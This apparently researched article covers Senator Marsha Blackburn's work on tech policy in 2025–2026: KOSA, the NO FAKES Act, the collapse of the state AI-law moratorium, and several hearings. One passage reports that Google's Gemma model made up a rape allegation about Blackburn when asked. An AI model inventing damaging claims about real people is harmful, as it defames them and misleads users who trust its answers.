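# Marsha Blackburn as chair of the Senate Commerce consumer protection subcommittee, 2025–2026

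## The subcommittee and Blackburn's agenda, January to May 2025

In the 119th Congress (2025–2026), Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, chairs two Senate subcommittees that deal with technology companies. She has led the Commerce Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy since early 2025, and she also leads the Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. In that time she has pushed bills on children's online safety and on AI copies of people's voices and faces, helped defeat a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and circulated her own draft of a national AI law. As of December 2026 she is governor-elect of Tennessee and due to leave the Senate.

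### What the chair can do

Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the full Commerce Committee, which has six subcommittees. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* lists eight Republicans and seven Democrats on Blackburn's subcommittee. John Hickenlooper of Colorado is the ranking member, or senior Democrat. Other members include John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar and Ed Markey, two Democrats who have worked with Blackburn on technology for years. Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the full committee, sit on every subcommittee ex officio.

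Blackburn and Hickenlooper swapped roles when the Senate majority changed. A table in Eno Transportation Weekly's *Senate Commerce (Finally) Assigns Subcommittees for New Congress* shows that in the previous Congress Hickenlooper chaired the panel, then called Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security, and Blackburn was ranking member. She had held that position since February 2021. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Continues Effort to Protect Consumer Privacy* (2021) listed the panel's subjects as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US Olympic and Paralympic Committee, the US Anti-Doping Agency, the office of the Secretary of Commerce, cybersecurity and data privacy. The parent committee sets a subcommittee's subjects and can change them, so the 2021 list is a rough guide to the current remit, and the new name suggests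 more emphasis on technology. The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, matters most here because several of Blackburn's bills would rely on it for enforcement.

The subcommittee chair's powers are fairly limited. Under the Senate Commerce Committee's published rules, one senator is a quorum for taking sworn testimony, so Blackburn can run a hearing more or less alone, and she can turn away a witness who files a written statement late. But she needs approval from both Cruz and Cantwell to hold a hearing outside Washington or to televise one. Subpoenas are issued by Cruz, as chair of the full committee, and he needs Cantwell's consent, 72 hours without a response from her, or a committee vote. Cruz wanted more freedom to issue them. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) noted in late June that Commerce had still not adopted its rules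 for the new Congress, probably because its members disagreed about letting Cruz issue subpoenas on his own.

As subcommittee chair, Blackburn had limited power to advance legislation. A bill normally needs a markup, a committee meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The committee's chair has the main say over which bills get one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024). Sending a bill to the Senate floor takes a majority of the full committee with at least one minority member present. Blackburn could hold hearings on her own bill, but it would not advance until Cruz, the committee's chair, put it on the agenda. She also had to bargain with Cruz over the moratorium that summer.

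The Judiciary subcommittee is smaller, with six Republicans and five Democrats, and Klobuchar is its ranking member. Commerce generally handles the regulation of businesses, and Judiciary handles legal rights that people enforce in court, including intellectual property. The Senate sent Blackburn's children's safety bill to Commerce and her bill on digital replicas to Judiciary. Privacy appears in both subcommittees' names, so she could take it up in either. The split was awkward for the children's bill because Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote it with her, sits on the Judiciary subcommittee but on none of the Commerce Committee's six subcommittees. This left much of the work of advancing the bill inside Commerce to Blackburn.

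### Her priorities

On 11 February 2025 Blackburn set out her plans at State of the Net, an internet policy conference. She began with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she said "has to be finished this year" (Blackburn, 2025, *Keynote with Senator Marsha Blackburn*). She argued that laws in the physical world stop people from exposing children to alcohol, tobacco and pornography, and that nothing equivalent exists online. She told the story of a 17-year-old who died after taking what he thought was a Xanax but was fentanyl, supplied by someone he had met on Snapchat. The Senate had voted 91 to 3 for KOSA in 2024, during the previous Congress, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, but the bill never became law.

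She next named cybersecurity as one of the big issues for the Commerce Committee. She pointed to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies, and to her bill that would have the Commerce Department review the security threat from routers made by firms under the jurisdiction of China and other adversaries. She also wanted more support for quantum computing and an audit of the radio spectrum that federal agencies hold.

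Blackburn was mostly friendly to AI, saying that policy "should be supporting this type of incredible development". But she worried about musicians and songwriters, whose voices anyone can now copy, and promoted two bills to protect them. The NO FAKES Act would make people liable for unauthorised digital replicas. The COPIED Act, which she introduced with Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, would give artists further protection against deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations). She also praised the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's 2024 law against unauthorised imitation of people's voices and likenesses, as the first of its kind in the country.

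A few sentences later she called for "a national preemptive online privacy standard". Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, and Congress can choose how far it goes. It can displace only the state laws that conflict with the federal one and let states go further. It can replace all state laws on the subject with one national rule. Or it can block state laws without putting a federal rule in their place, which was the main complaint against the moratorium.

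Blackburn's earlier privacy bills would have set uniform national rules, and her office has described the alternative as a "patchwork of state regimes". But in this speech she praised a state AI law while also asking for federal preemption. These positions are consistent if preemption must come with a worthwhile federal law, and the texts of her bills support that reading.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

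Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced KOSA on 14 May 2025, with Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, as co-sponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) defines a covered platform as an online platform, online video game, messaging app or video streaming service that minors (people under 17) use or are reasonably likely to use. Exemptions include email, broadband providers, ordinary text messaging, non-profits, schools, libraries, news sites, business software and virtual private networks.

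The core of the bill is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. KOSA ties the duty to "design features", which are features that get minors to use a platform more often, for longer or more actively. Infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications, rewards for time spent, in-game purchases and filters that alter a person's appearance all count. A platform would have to use reasonable care in creating and running such features so as to prevent and mitigate these harms to minors:

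- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, where the symptoms are objectively verifiable and clinically diagnosable and relate to compulsive use
- patterns of use that indicate compulsive use
- physical violence, or online harassment severe enough to affect a major life activity
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the distribution, sale or use of narcotics, tobacco, cannabis, gambling or alcohol
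- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

Suppose a video app plays one clip after another all night and some of its 15-year-old users stop sleeping. The bill's list of harms includes compulsive use, which it defines to cover use that significantly affects sleep. The FTC would have to show that a reasonable and prudent person would agree that the company could have foreseen the harm and that autoplay contributed to it. The remaining dispute would be over what the company did. If it had switched autoplay off at night for teenagers, it might well have met the standard, even if some of them stayed up anyway.

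The bill has limits meant to protect speech. A platform does not have to stop a minor from deliberately searching for something, and no government body may enforce the duty based on the viewpoints users express. Some civil liberties groups still think the duty may violate the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

The bill also sets more concrete rules. When a platform knows that a user is a minor, it must start the account on the most protective settings and offer ways to limit contact from other users, restrict sharing of the minor's location and opt out of personalised recommendations. "Knows" includes knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply, but the bill doesn't require platforms to verify ages. The duty of care applies whether or not a platform knows that a user is a minor. Platforms must also give parents tools to limit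 time and purchases, and these tools are on by default for children under 13. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users in the United States must respond to reports of harm within 10 days, and smaller ones within 21. A separate part of the bill would let users of any age switch from a feed that relies on their personal data to one that doesn't.

The FTC would enforce all of KOSA. State attorneys general could sue over the safeguards and the disclosure and transparency rules, but not over the duty of care, and they couldn't use a breach of that duty as the basis for liability under state law. The part of the bill that Blackburn cares about most would therefore depend on a single federal agency. The bill would preempt only state laws that conflict with it, and states could still give minors stronger protections. The Commerce Committee voted to advance an amended version on 5 August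 2026, almost fifteen months after the bill was reintroduced.

### The NO FAKES Act

Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the NO FAKES Act on 9 April 2025 with Blackburn, Klobuchar and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The definition covers performances that never happened and real ones whose fundamental character has been altered.

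People could license the right while alive but not sell it. A licence could last at most 10 years. For someone under 18, the limit would be 5 years, a court would have to approve the licence, and it would end when they turned 18. These limits would not apply to union agreements that deal with digital replicas. After death, the right would pass to the person's heirs for 10 years. They could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, as long as they kept making public use of the voice or likeness.

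Anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable, as would anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, or who markets a tool for that purpose. The maker of a general-purpose AI system would not be liable just because the system can produce replicas. An individual would have to know that the replica is unauthorised, or deliberately avoid finding out, while an online service would be liable only after receiving a proper notice or a court order, or deliberately avoiding receiving one.

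Notice and takedown would work as follows:

1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the material to the agent whom the service has designated.
2. The service removes the material as soon as is technically and practically feasible.
3. Sites built around user uploads must also take down later uploads of the same work, which they find by matching a digital fingerprint.
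4. The service tells both the complainant and the uploader what it has removed.

The third step spares the victim from reporting the same clip repeatedly. Under the bill, anyone who knowingly sends a false notice must pay at least $25,000. An uploader who thinks a removal was wrong has little recourse short of a lawsuit. The sponsors addressed this gap in 2026 by adding a counter-notice procedure, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*.

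An individual who posts an unauthorised replica would owe $5,000 per work, or the victim's actual losses plus the profits from the replica, whichever is greater. An online service would owe $25,000 per work if it had tried in good faith to comply, and up to $750,000 if it had not. Labelling the replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

The exceptions cover news, documentary and biographical uses, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting appearances. The documentary exception does not apply if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part, and none of the exceptions covers sexually explicit material.

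Section 230, a federal provision, generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The NO FAKES Act classifies its new right as intellectual property, so platforms couldn't use Section 230 as a defense against claims under the bill. KOSA leaves Section 230 unchanged.

The NO FAKES Act would preempt state law much more strongly than KOSA. It would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except under laws that already existed on 2 January 2025 or that target sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The ELVIS Act dates from 2024, so it would survive, but a similar state law passed in 2026 would mostly be preempted.

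### The deepfake hearing of 21 May

Blackburn used the Judiciary subcommittee to promote the bill. Five witnesses testified at its hearing on 21 May (transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, 2025). Two days earlier, President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of notice.

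Martina McBride, a country singer from Nashville, described a fan who sold a house and sent the money to an impostor, believing the impostor was McBride. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, cited a statement of support from almost 400 performers and warned that Congress had little time to act. Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation testified that 98 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic and that 99 percent of the people they target are women. Price wanted the NO FAKES Act in addition to the Take It Down Act because NO FAKES would let victims bring their own lawsuits.

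The most useful evidence came from Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, which had tested six voice-cloning tools readily available online. Four had no reasonable technical means of confirming that the speaker had consented; the customer only had to tick a box. The sample was small, but it showed how easily someone can clone a voice without consent. Brookman also said the FTC had about 1,200 staff to cover the entire economy, down from around 1,700 in the past, and that more cuts were coming. That is a problem for KOSA, because only the FTC could enforce its duty of care.

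Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy, supported the bill, partly because it would replace "a patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks". But when Blackburn asked whether YouTube would take hours or days to remove a fake after a notice, Carlos couldn't say. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether Google trains its AI models on music that artists upload, and she replied that YouTube shares data "in accordance with our agreements".

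The hearing was a weak test of the bill. No witness argued against the bill, and the free speech objection came up only when Coons asked Carlos about it. Carlos pointed to the exceptions for parody, satire and news.

The moratorium kept coming up, though it was not on the agenda. The House was about to vote on a budget bill that would bar states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Price said this would signal to AI companies that they could do as they liked in the meantime, and Brookman called it "the wrong idea". Klobuchar argued that Congress moves faster when companies are tired of a patchwork of state laws and want a single rule, so a moratorium would remove one of the main reasons to pass anything.

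Blackburn then brought up the ELVIS Act herself. She said Tennessee needed those protections and "until we pass something that is federally preemptive ...". Klobuchar called it an excellent statement. Blackburn was objecting to the removal of state protections before federal ones existed, which left her free to support preemption once Congress had passed its own law. The House passed the moratorium the next day.

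## The fight over the moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

A short provision in the budget bill that the House passed on 22 May would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years, with a few exceptions, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had added the ban less than two weeks earlier. Tina Nguyen reported in The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, admitted on 3 June that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted no.

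Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed a moratorium in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Supporters wanted to spare companies from following fifty sets of rules while Congress wrote a single national set. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a May hearing that he found it very hard to imagine how his company would comply with all fifty (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). Congress had no national law ready, which weakened the supporters' argument.

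### Attaching the ban to broadband money

Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Republicans had 53 seats. Budget reconciliation bills need only a simple majority. But R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" matter out of these bills. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what counts as extraneous. A plain ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money, so it was unlikely to satisfy the rule.

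Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which has about $42 billion for extending internet access. The text his committee released on 5 June involved $500 million in new BEAD money and would have denied states the whole $42 billion unless they certified that they were complying with the moratorium, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the condition and renamed the ban a "temporary pause". Supporters described the new version as a condition on the $500 million alone. The parliamentarian allowed it on 27 June, News From The States reported.

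This solved the procedural problem but made the politics worse, because states that wanted to keep their AI laws seemed to risk losing their broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025) argued that even the rewritten text probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk. By the end of the month, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

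Blackburn campaigned against the moratorium alongside Cantwell. On 18 June they held an online briefing with their states' attorneys general, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Nick Brown of Washington. In the transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), Blackburn argued that such a policy did not belong in a reconciliation bill and repeated her point from the May hearing that federal protections should come first. Brown listed Washington laws he expected to lose, including rules on deepfakes of political candidates and on fabricated sexual images.

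Skrmetti said Tennessee's ordinary consumer protection laws already covered some harmful uses of AI, such as fixing rents or the price of chicken. He thought the state could argue that the moratorium exempted these laws, but technology companies would argue the opposite, and he had no guarantee of winning. Eleven days later, the dispute over Blackburn's compromise was about the same exemption.

### The Blackburn–Cruz text

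On Sunday 29 June Blackburn dropped her plan to strike the moratorium and agreed on new wording with Cruz. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025), she welcomed exemptions for state laws that protect "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", and said she looked forward to passing KOSA with Cruz. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she took the deal partly because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance the bill.

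The Congressional Record (2025) prints the text in full as amendment 2602. Its main clauses would have worked like this:

- Congress would add $500 million to BEAD, which states could spend on broadband or AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department would use $25 million of it to negotiate bulk discounts, and states would have to use those deals or find equally good ones.
- For five years after the bill became law, a state that took any of this money could not enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any process based on AI, statistics or data analytics whose scores, classifications or recommendations materially influence or replace human decisions.
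- Laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI, or simplified permits and procurement for it, would be exempt.
- A law that put a substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard or civil liability, would be exempt only if the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law, meaning one that covers a kind of conduct whatever technology is used.
- The text gave examples of generally applicable law: rules on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as common law. Such laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden", in order to reasonably carry out their broader purposes.
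- Any fee or bond would have to be reasonable, reflect costs and treat AI in the same way as comparable systems.
- The Commerce Department could take back grant funds from a state that accepted the new money and then broke the conditions.

The clause on taking back funds was not limited to the new $500 million. On a plain reading, a state with $800 million in BEAD grants could put all of it at risk by accepting $10 million more. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), by two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, argues that a court would most likely read the moratorium as reaching all $42.45 billion. It also argues that companies could enforce the moratorium themselves. The text outright prohibited states from enforcing AI laws, so a company sued by a state under such a law could use the moratorium as a defence.

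Critics disagreed about how many states the moratorium would bind. Cantwell warned that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until it took the new money (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). But a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) expected many states with AI laws to turn the money down, since $500 million comes to only about $10 million a state. Their refusal would leave in place the patchwork of state laws that the moratorium was supposed to remove.

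### Would the ELVIS Act have survived?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act was one of the laws Blackburn most wanted to save. It took effect in July 2024 and added voices to a state right of publicity that dates from 1984. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) defines a voice as a sound that is readily identifiable as a particular person's, whether real or simulated. People can sue anyone who uses their voice or likeness in advertising without permission, knowingly makes an unauthorised copy of it available to the public, or knowingly distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract.

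Suppose Tennessee had accepted some of the $500 million, and a company had sold an app built to sing in the voice of one famous Nashville musician. If the musician had sued under the provision on tools, the company could have argued that the moratorium blocked the claim.

A court would probably find that a state "enforces" a law when a private person sues under it. The requirements restricted by the text included civil liability, and its exemption for rights of publicity would make little sense if the text didn't cover private lawsuits at all. The court would also easily find that the ELVIS Act regulates AI here, because the act makes the supplier of the software liable.

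The harder question is whether the Act is generally applicable. The musician has a decent argument that it is, since the text listed voice protection as an example of such a law. The Act doesn't mention AI by name, and Dickinson Wright's *Suspicious Minds* pointed out that its definition of voice could apply to human imitators such as cover bands. The company would reply that the provision on tools applies to almost nothing outside AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described that provision as taking "direct aim at AI platforms".

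Even if the musician won that argument, the court would still have to apply the burden test. Nearly everyone who sells a tool for copying a specific person's voice is selling AI software, so AI companies would bear nearly all of the burden. If "disproportionate" means heavier on AI than on other technologies, the company would probably win. The musician could answer that the court should weigh the burden against the law's purpose of stopping unauthorised copying, and that liability for tools built to do such copying is not excessive. The text did not make clear which comparison a court should use.

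Other parts of the Act would have had a better chance of surviving the moratorium. The advertising provision, for example, applies equally to a human impressionist in a car commercial, and most of that provision is older than generative AI.

*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), published late on the evening of 29 June, concluded that the ELVIS Act would probably lose its exemption. Part of the argument was that a comma separated the burden test from the long list before it, which suggested that the test applied to every item. A court could instead apply the test only to the last item, "a body of common law", which would leave the ELVIS Act safe. Against this reading, Arnold and Bullock argued that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular, so a test for common law alone would have little point.

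Thierer disagreed in R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He thought the moratorium already exempted generally applicable laws and the new wording only made this explicit. He accused some opponents of trying to scare people with talk of loopholes. He expected states to stretch the exemption to cover AI regulations not labeled as such.

Arnold and Bullock have the better argument about the ELVIS Act. They worked through the wording, while Thierer rejected the critics' reading without explaining what the burden test would do instead. His prediction about the states is still plausible, because legislators who knew the test could write laws that avoided it.

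If Thierer was right, Blackburn's list of examples added almost nothing, and her main gain was shortening the moratorium from ten years to five. If Arnold and Bullock were right, she had made things worse, because the previous version exempted generally applicable laws without any burden test.

### Why Blackburn backed out

The deal lasted about a day. On Monday 30 June the coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, arguing that any law written in response to AI burdens AI by design and that the ELVIS Act would likely fail the test. Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment to remove the moratorium. That evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", Axios reported. She then filed her own amendment to strike the moratorium, with Cantwell as co-sponsor.

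The best-documented explanation is that Blackburn came to think the exemptions wouldn't work. The coalition's public letter is consistent with her statement on the Senate floor that there were "problems with the language". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the letter appeared to have sparked her reversal and that she walked away when Cruz wouldn't remove the burden test. That last detail rests on his account, not on a document. Transformer traced the argument to an earlier analysis by Arnold and Bullock, which advocacy groups brought to Senate leaders' attention that Monday.

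Two conservative activists give a different account. Mike Davis, a lawyer who runs the Article III Project, went on Steve Bannon's podcast that morning to attack the compromise. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon said he phoned Blackburn, promised her his audience's support and told her she didn't have to compromise. A spokesperson for Blackburn disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

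Most of this account comes from Davis and Bannon, who had a strong incentive to claim credit. But Nguyen reported that Bannon announced Blackburn's withdrawal on air at around 6pm, two hours before she confirmed it. So he was probably in touch with her, though that doesn't mean he changed her mind.

Cruz blamed "outside interests". In his floor speech, recorded in the Congressional Record, he named the Chinese government, the California governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "transgender groups", among others. He gave no evidence that any of them had influenced Blackburn. Weingarten has a weak connection, because her union signed the coalition's letter, but so did conservative groups such as the Center for Arizona Policy. Brown and O'Brien noted that Cruz left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who opposed the moratorium.

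Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) gives her explanation that Congress could not block states from protecting people until it passed preemptive federal laws such as KOSA and an online privacy framework. She had said much the same in May and June, and she later wrote a preemptive AI bill herself. But this can't explain the timing of her reversal, because Congress had not passed those laws when she accepted the deal on 29 June either.

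Overnight, the groups Blackburn had tried to protect told her the exemptions would fail. The burden test is therefore the most likely reason for her reversal. Bannon's offer of support may have made it easier for her to back out.

### The 99–1 vote

If every Democrat voted for the amendment to strike the moratorium, it needed only four Republican votes to pass. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already supported it, and Susan Collins of Maine became the fourth Republican when she joined the amendment (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025).

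Cruz's remaining hope was support from President Trump. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and Lutnick and the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, had both publicly supported a moratorium. Davis said he had texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. Lobbyists waited through the night for a statement from the president, but he did not issue one.

The Senate took up the moratorium after 4am on 1 July. Cruz called up the Blackburn–Cruz text, spoke about it and then withdrew it. He said many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter, and he suggested using a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment 2814, which struck the whole section. A voice vote would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, and the amendment passed by 99 to 1 in record vote 363, with Cruz voting to strike his own provision.

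Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He had said he would oppose the entire budget bill, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. Tillis did vote no on each of the previous six roll calls, but that is weak evidence by itself because five were on Democratic proposals that nearly all Republicans opposed. He was also a sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, and his vote should not be taken as a sign that he supported the moratorium.

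The tally is also a poor measure of how many senators opposed a moratorium. No senator had to vote on the five-year version, which Cruz claimed would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. Nguyen likewise reported that Republicans seemed to have the votes on Monday morning. Once the fourth Republican backed the amendment, it was almost certain to pass, and a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have annoyed governors and activists without saving it.

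A better estimate of firm opposition is about 51 senators, counting the 47 in the Democratic caucus and the four Republicans who had already broken with Cruz. Even that is generous, because it includes Blackburn, who had been willing to accept a five-year moratorium the day before. People close to the talks told Axios that her broken deal with Cruz could make KOSA harder to pass (*What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025). That week, Guthrie said he would look for another way to preempt state AI laws.

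## Children's safety, creators, privacy and company oversight, July 2025 to December 2026

Blackburn's break with Cruz over the moratorium seemed likely to set back her bills. A week after the budget bill passed, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote for the IAPP that the leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with her, and that KOSA and the NO FAKES Act were "much less likely to move forward this term" unless those relationships recovered. His forecast was about half right. Cruz's committee approved KOSA, but not until August 2026, and neither bill appears to have become law by early December. KOSA's biggest obstacle, however, was a dispute with House leaders that predated the moratorium.

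### The privacy hearing of 30 July 2025

Blackburn took up privacy in the Judiciary subcommittee. She opened its hearing on 30 July by asking for a national standard that would be "comprehensive and enforceable", limit data collection and require meaningful consent. All five witnesses also wanted a federal law, but Hendrix's *Transcript* (2025) shows that they disagreed on most of what would make such a law strong or weak.

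They began with data minimisation, a rule that companies may collect only the data they need for the service a person has asked for. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy research and advocacy group, thought any federal law needed a strong version of it. He argued that consent does not protect people, because companies write everything they might do into a privacy policy and nobody reads it. Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection until January 2025, said that when the FTC accused companies of misusing data, their lawyers always replied that the privacy policy had disclosed it. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software to other businesses, agreed that minimisation mattered but wanted a standard flexible enough for products to keep improving.

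Paul Martino, who represented a coalition of main-street businesses, was more concerned with who would have to follow the rules. All 20 state privacy laws separate "controllers", which decide how and why to collect data, from "processors", which handle data for controllers. An online clothes shop is a controller, and the companies that track its deliveries and run its customer service software are processors. Goodloe wanted to keep this distinction. Martino thought it let large technology companies off too lightly, since a small shop has to accept whatever contract they offer. He said those companies had refused to support an earlier federal bill until its minimisation rule covered only controllers.

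Martino wanted one national law to preempt state laws, so that people's rights would not change as they drove from Washington into Virginia. Butler and Levine wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Butler named nine federal privacy statutes that he said leave states this freedom, though one of them, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, does block state rules on several subjects. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, said that preemption becomes more important as a federal law gets broader. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, gave an example of what states could lose if a federal law replaced theirs. From January 2026, Californians would be able to ask more than 500 data brokers to delete their data through a single web page.

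The witnesses also split over private lawsuits. Butler thought people had to be able to sue because no single agency could police so much data collection. Thayer preferred government enforcement. He contrasted a $1.4 billion privacy settlement that Texas won from Google with a $95 million settlement in a consumer lawsuit against Apple, about a third of which would go to lawyers. The cases involved different companies and different conduct, so the comparison doesn't prove much. Goodloe also wanted regulators to lead, and Martino wanted businesses to get notice and a chance to fix mistakes.

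The liveliest exchange was about surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to estimate the most each customer will pay. Levine said Delta Air Lines executives had boasted to investors about moving toward this practice. Delta told senators soon afterwards that it did not use personal data to set individual prices. Levine also mentioned a California lawsuit alleging that Target raised prices in its app while shoppers were inside its stores.

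Blackburn asked for a show of hands on whether to ban the practice. Levine said yes. Martino asked how she would define it, then insisted for the record that he had not raised his hand. He argued that competition keeps retailers from overcharging and that customers choose to join loyalty schemes. Levine accepted tracking purchases in exchange for coupons, but he objected to companies using searches, location and other data that customers had not knowingly traded for a discount. Martino never really answered that objection.

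Blackburn complained about the "patchwork" of state laws, but she didn't say whether states should be able to go further than a federal law or whether people should be able to sue, both of which a privacy bill must address. She called the hearing the first in a series, but she does not appear to have introduced a separate comprehensive privacy bill afterwards.

### Meta, Google and sports betting

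On 9 September 2025, at the Judiciary subcommittee's next major technology hearing, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that the company had suppressed research on harm to children who use its virtual reality products. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the recording deleted. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved almost 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

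That number doesn't disprove the allegation, because Meta could have approved many studies and still deleted the worst findings. The hearing could not settle the matter either, and it led to no penalty for Meta. It mainly helped Blackburn argue for KOSA, which would require large platforms to undergo independent audits.

Her complaint to Google had a quicker effect. It began at a full Commerce Committee hearing on 29 October 2025, where she questioned a Google executive about false statements that the company's AI had produced about Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. The next day she wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about Gemma, a family of AI models that developers can download. When someone asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma produced a made-up allegation set during a 1987 state senate campaign, although she ran in 1998.

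Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers elsewhere. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. Blackburn called the answer defamation and saw a pattern of bias against conservatives. She had good reason to be angry, but one false answer is weak evidence of political bias, because language models make up facts about all sorts of people.

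The Commerce subcommittee did much less than the Judiciary subcommittee, which held three hearings on technology in less than four months of 2025. At the end of May 2026, about seventeen months into the Congress, the Commerce subcommittee's web page listed only one hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *No Sure Bets*, on sports betting, though the list may be incomplete.

The betting hearing touched on Blackburn's other work, since gambling is one of the harms that KOSA covers. In her opening statement, excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Consumer Protection Subcommittee Chairman Blackburn Leads Hearing on Protecting Sports Integrity*, she said that over a third of boys aged 11 to 17 had admitted to gambling in the past year. Of those who had seen gambling content online, she said, 60 percent reported that social media algorithms had shown it to them. She also worried that prediction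 markets, where people trade contracts on the results of events, let people bet on sports without state oversight.

### The House version of KOSA

House leaders had opposed KOSA's duty of care since the previous Congress. In December 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers had to be sure it would not lead to violations of free speech, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. A House discussion draft (bill text circulated for comment) in November 2025 also left out the duty, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The House objection was already six months old when Blackburn broke with Cruz, so the break can't have caused it.

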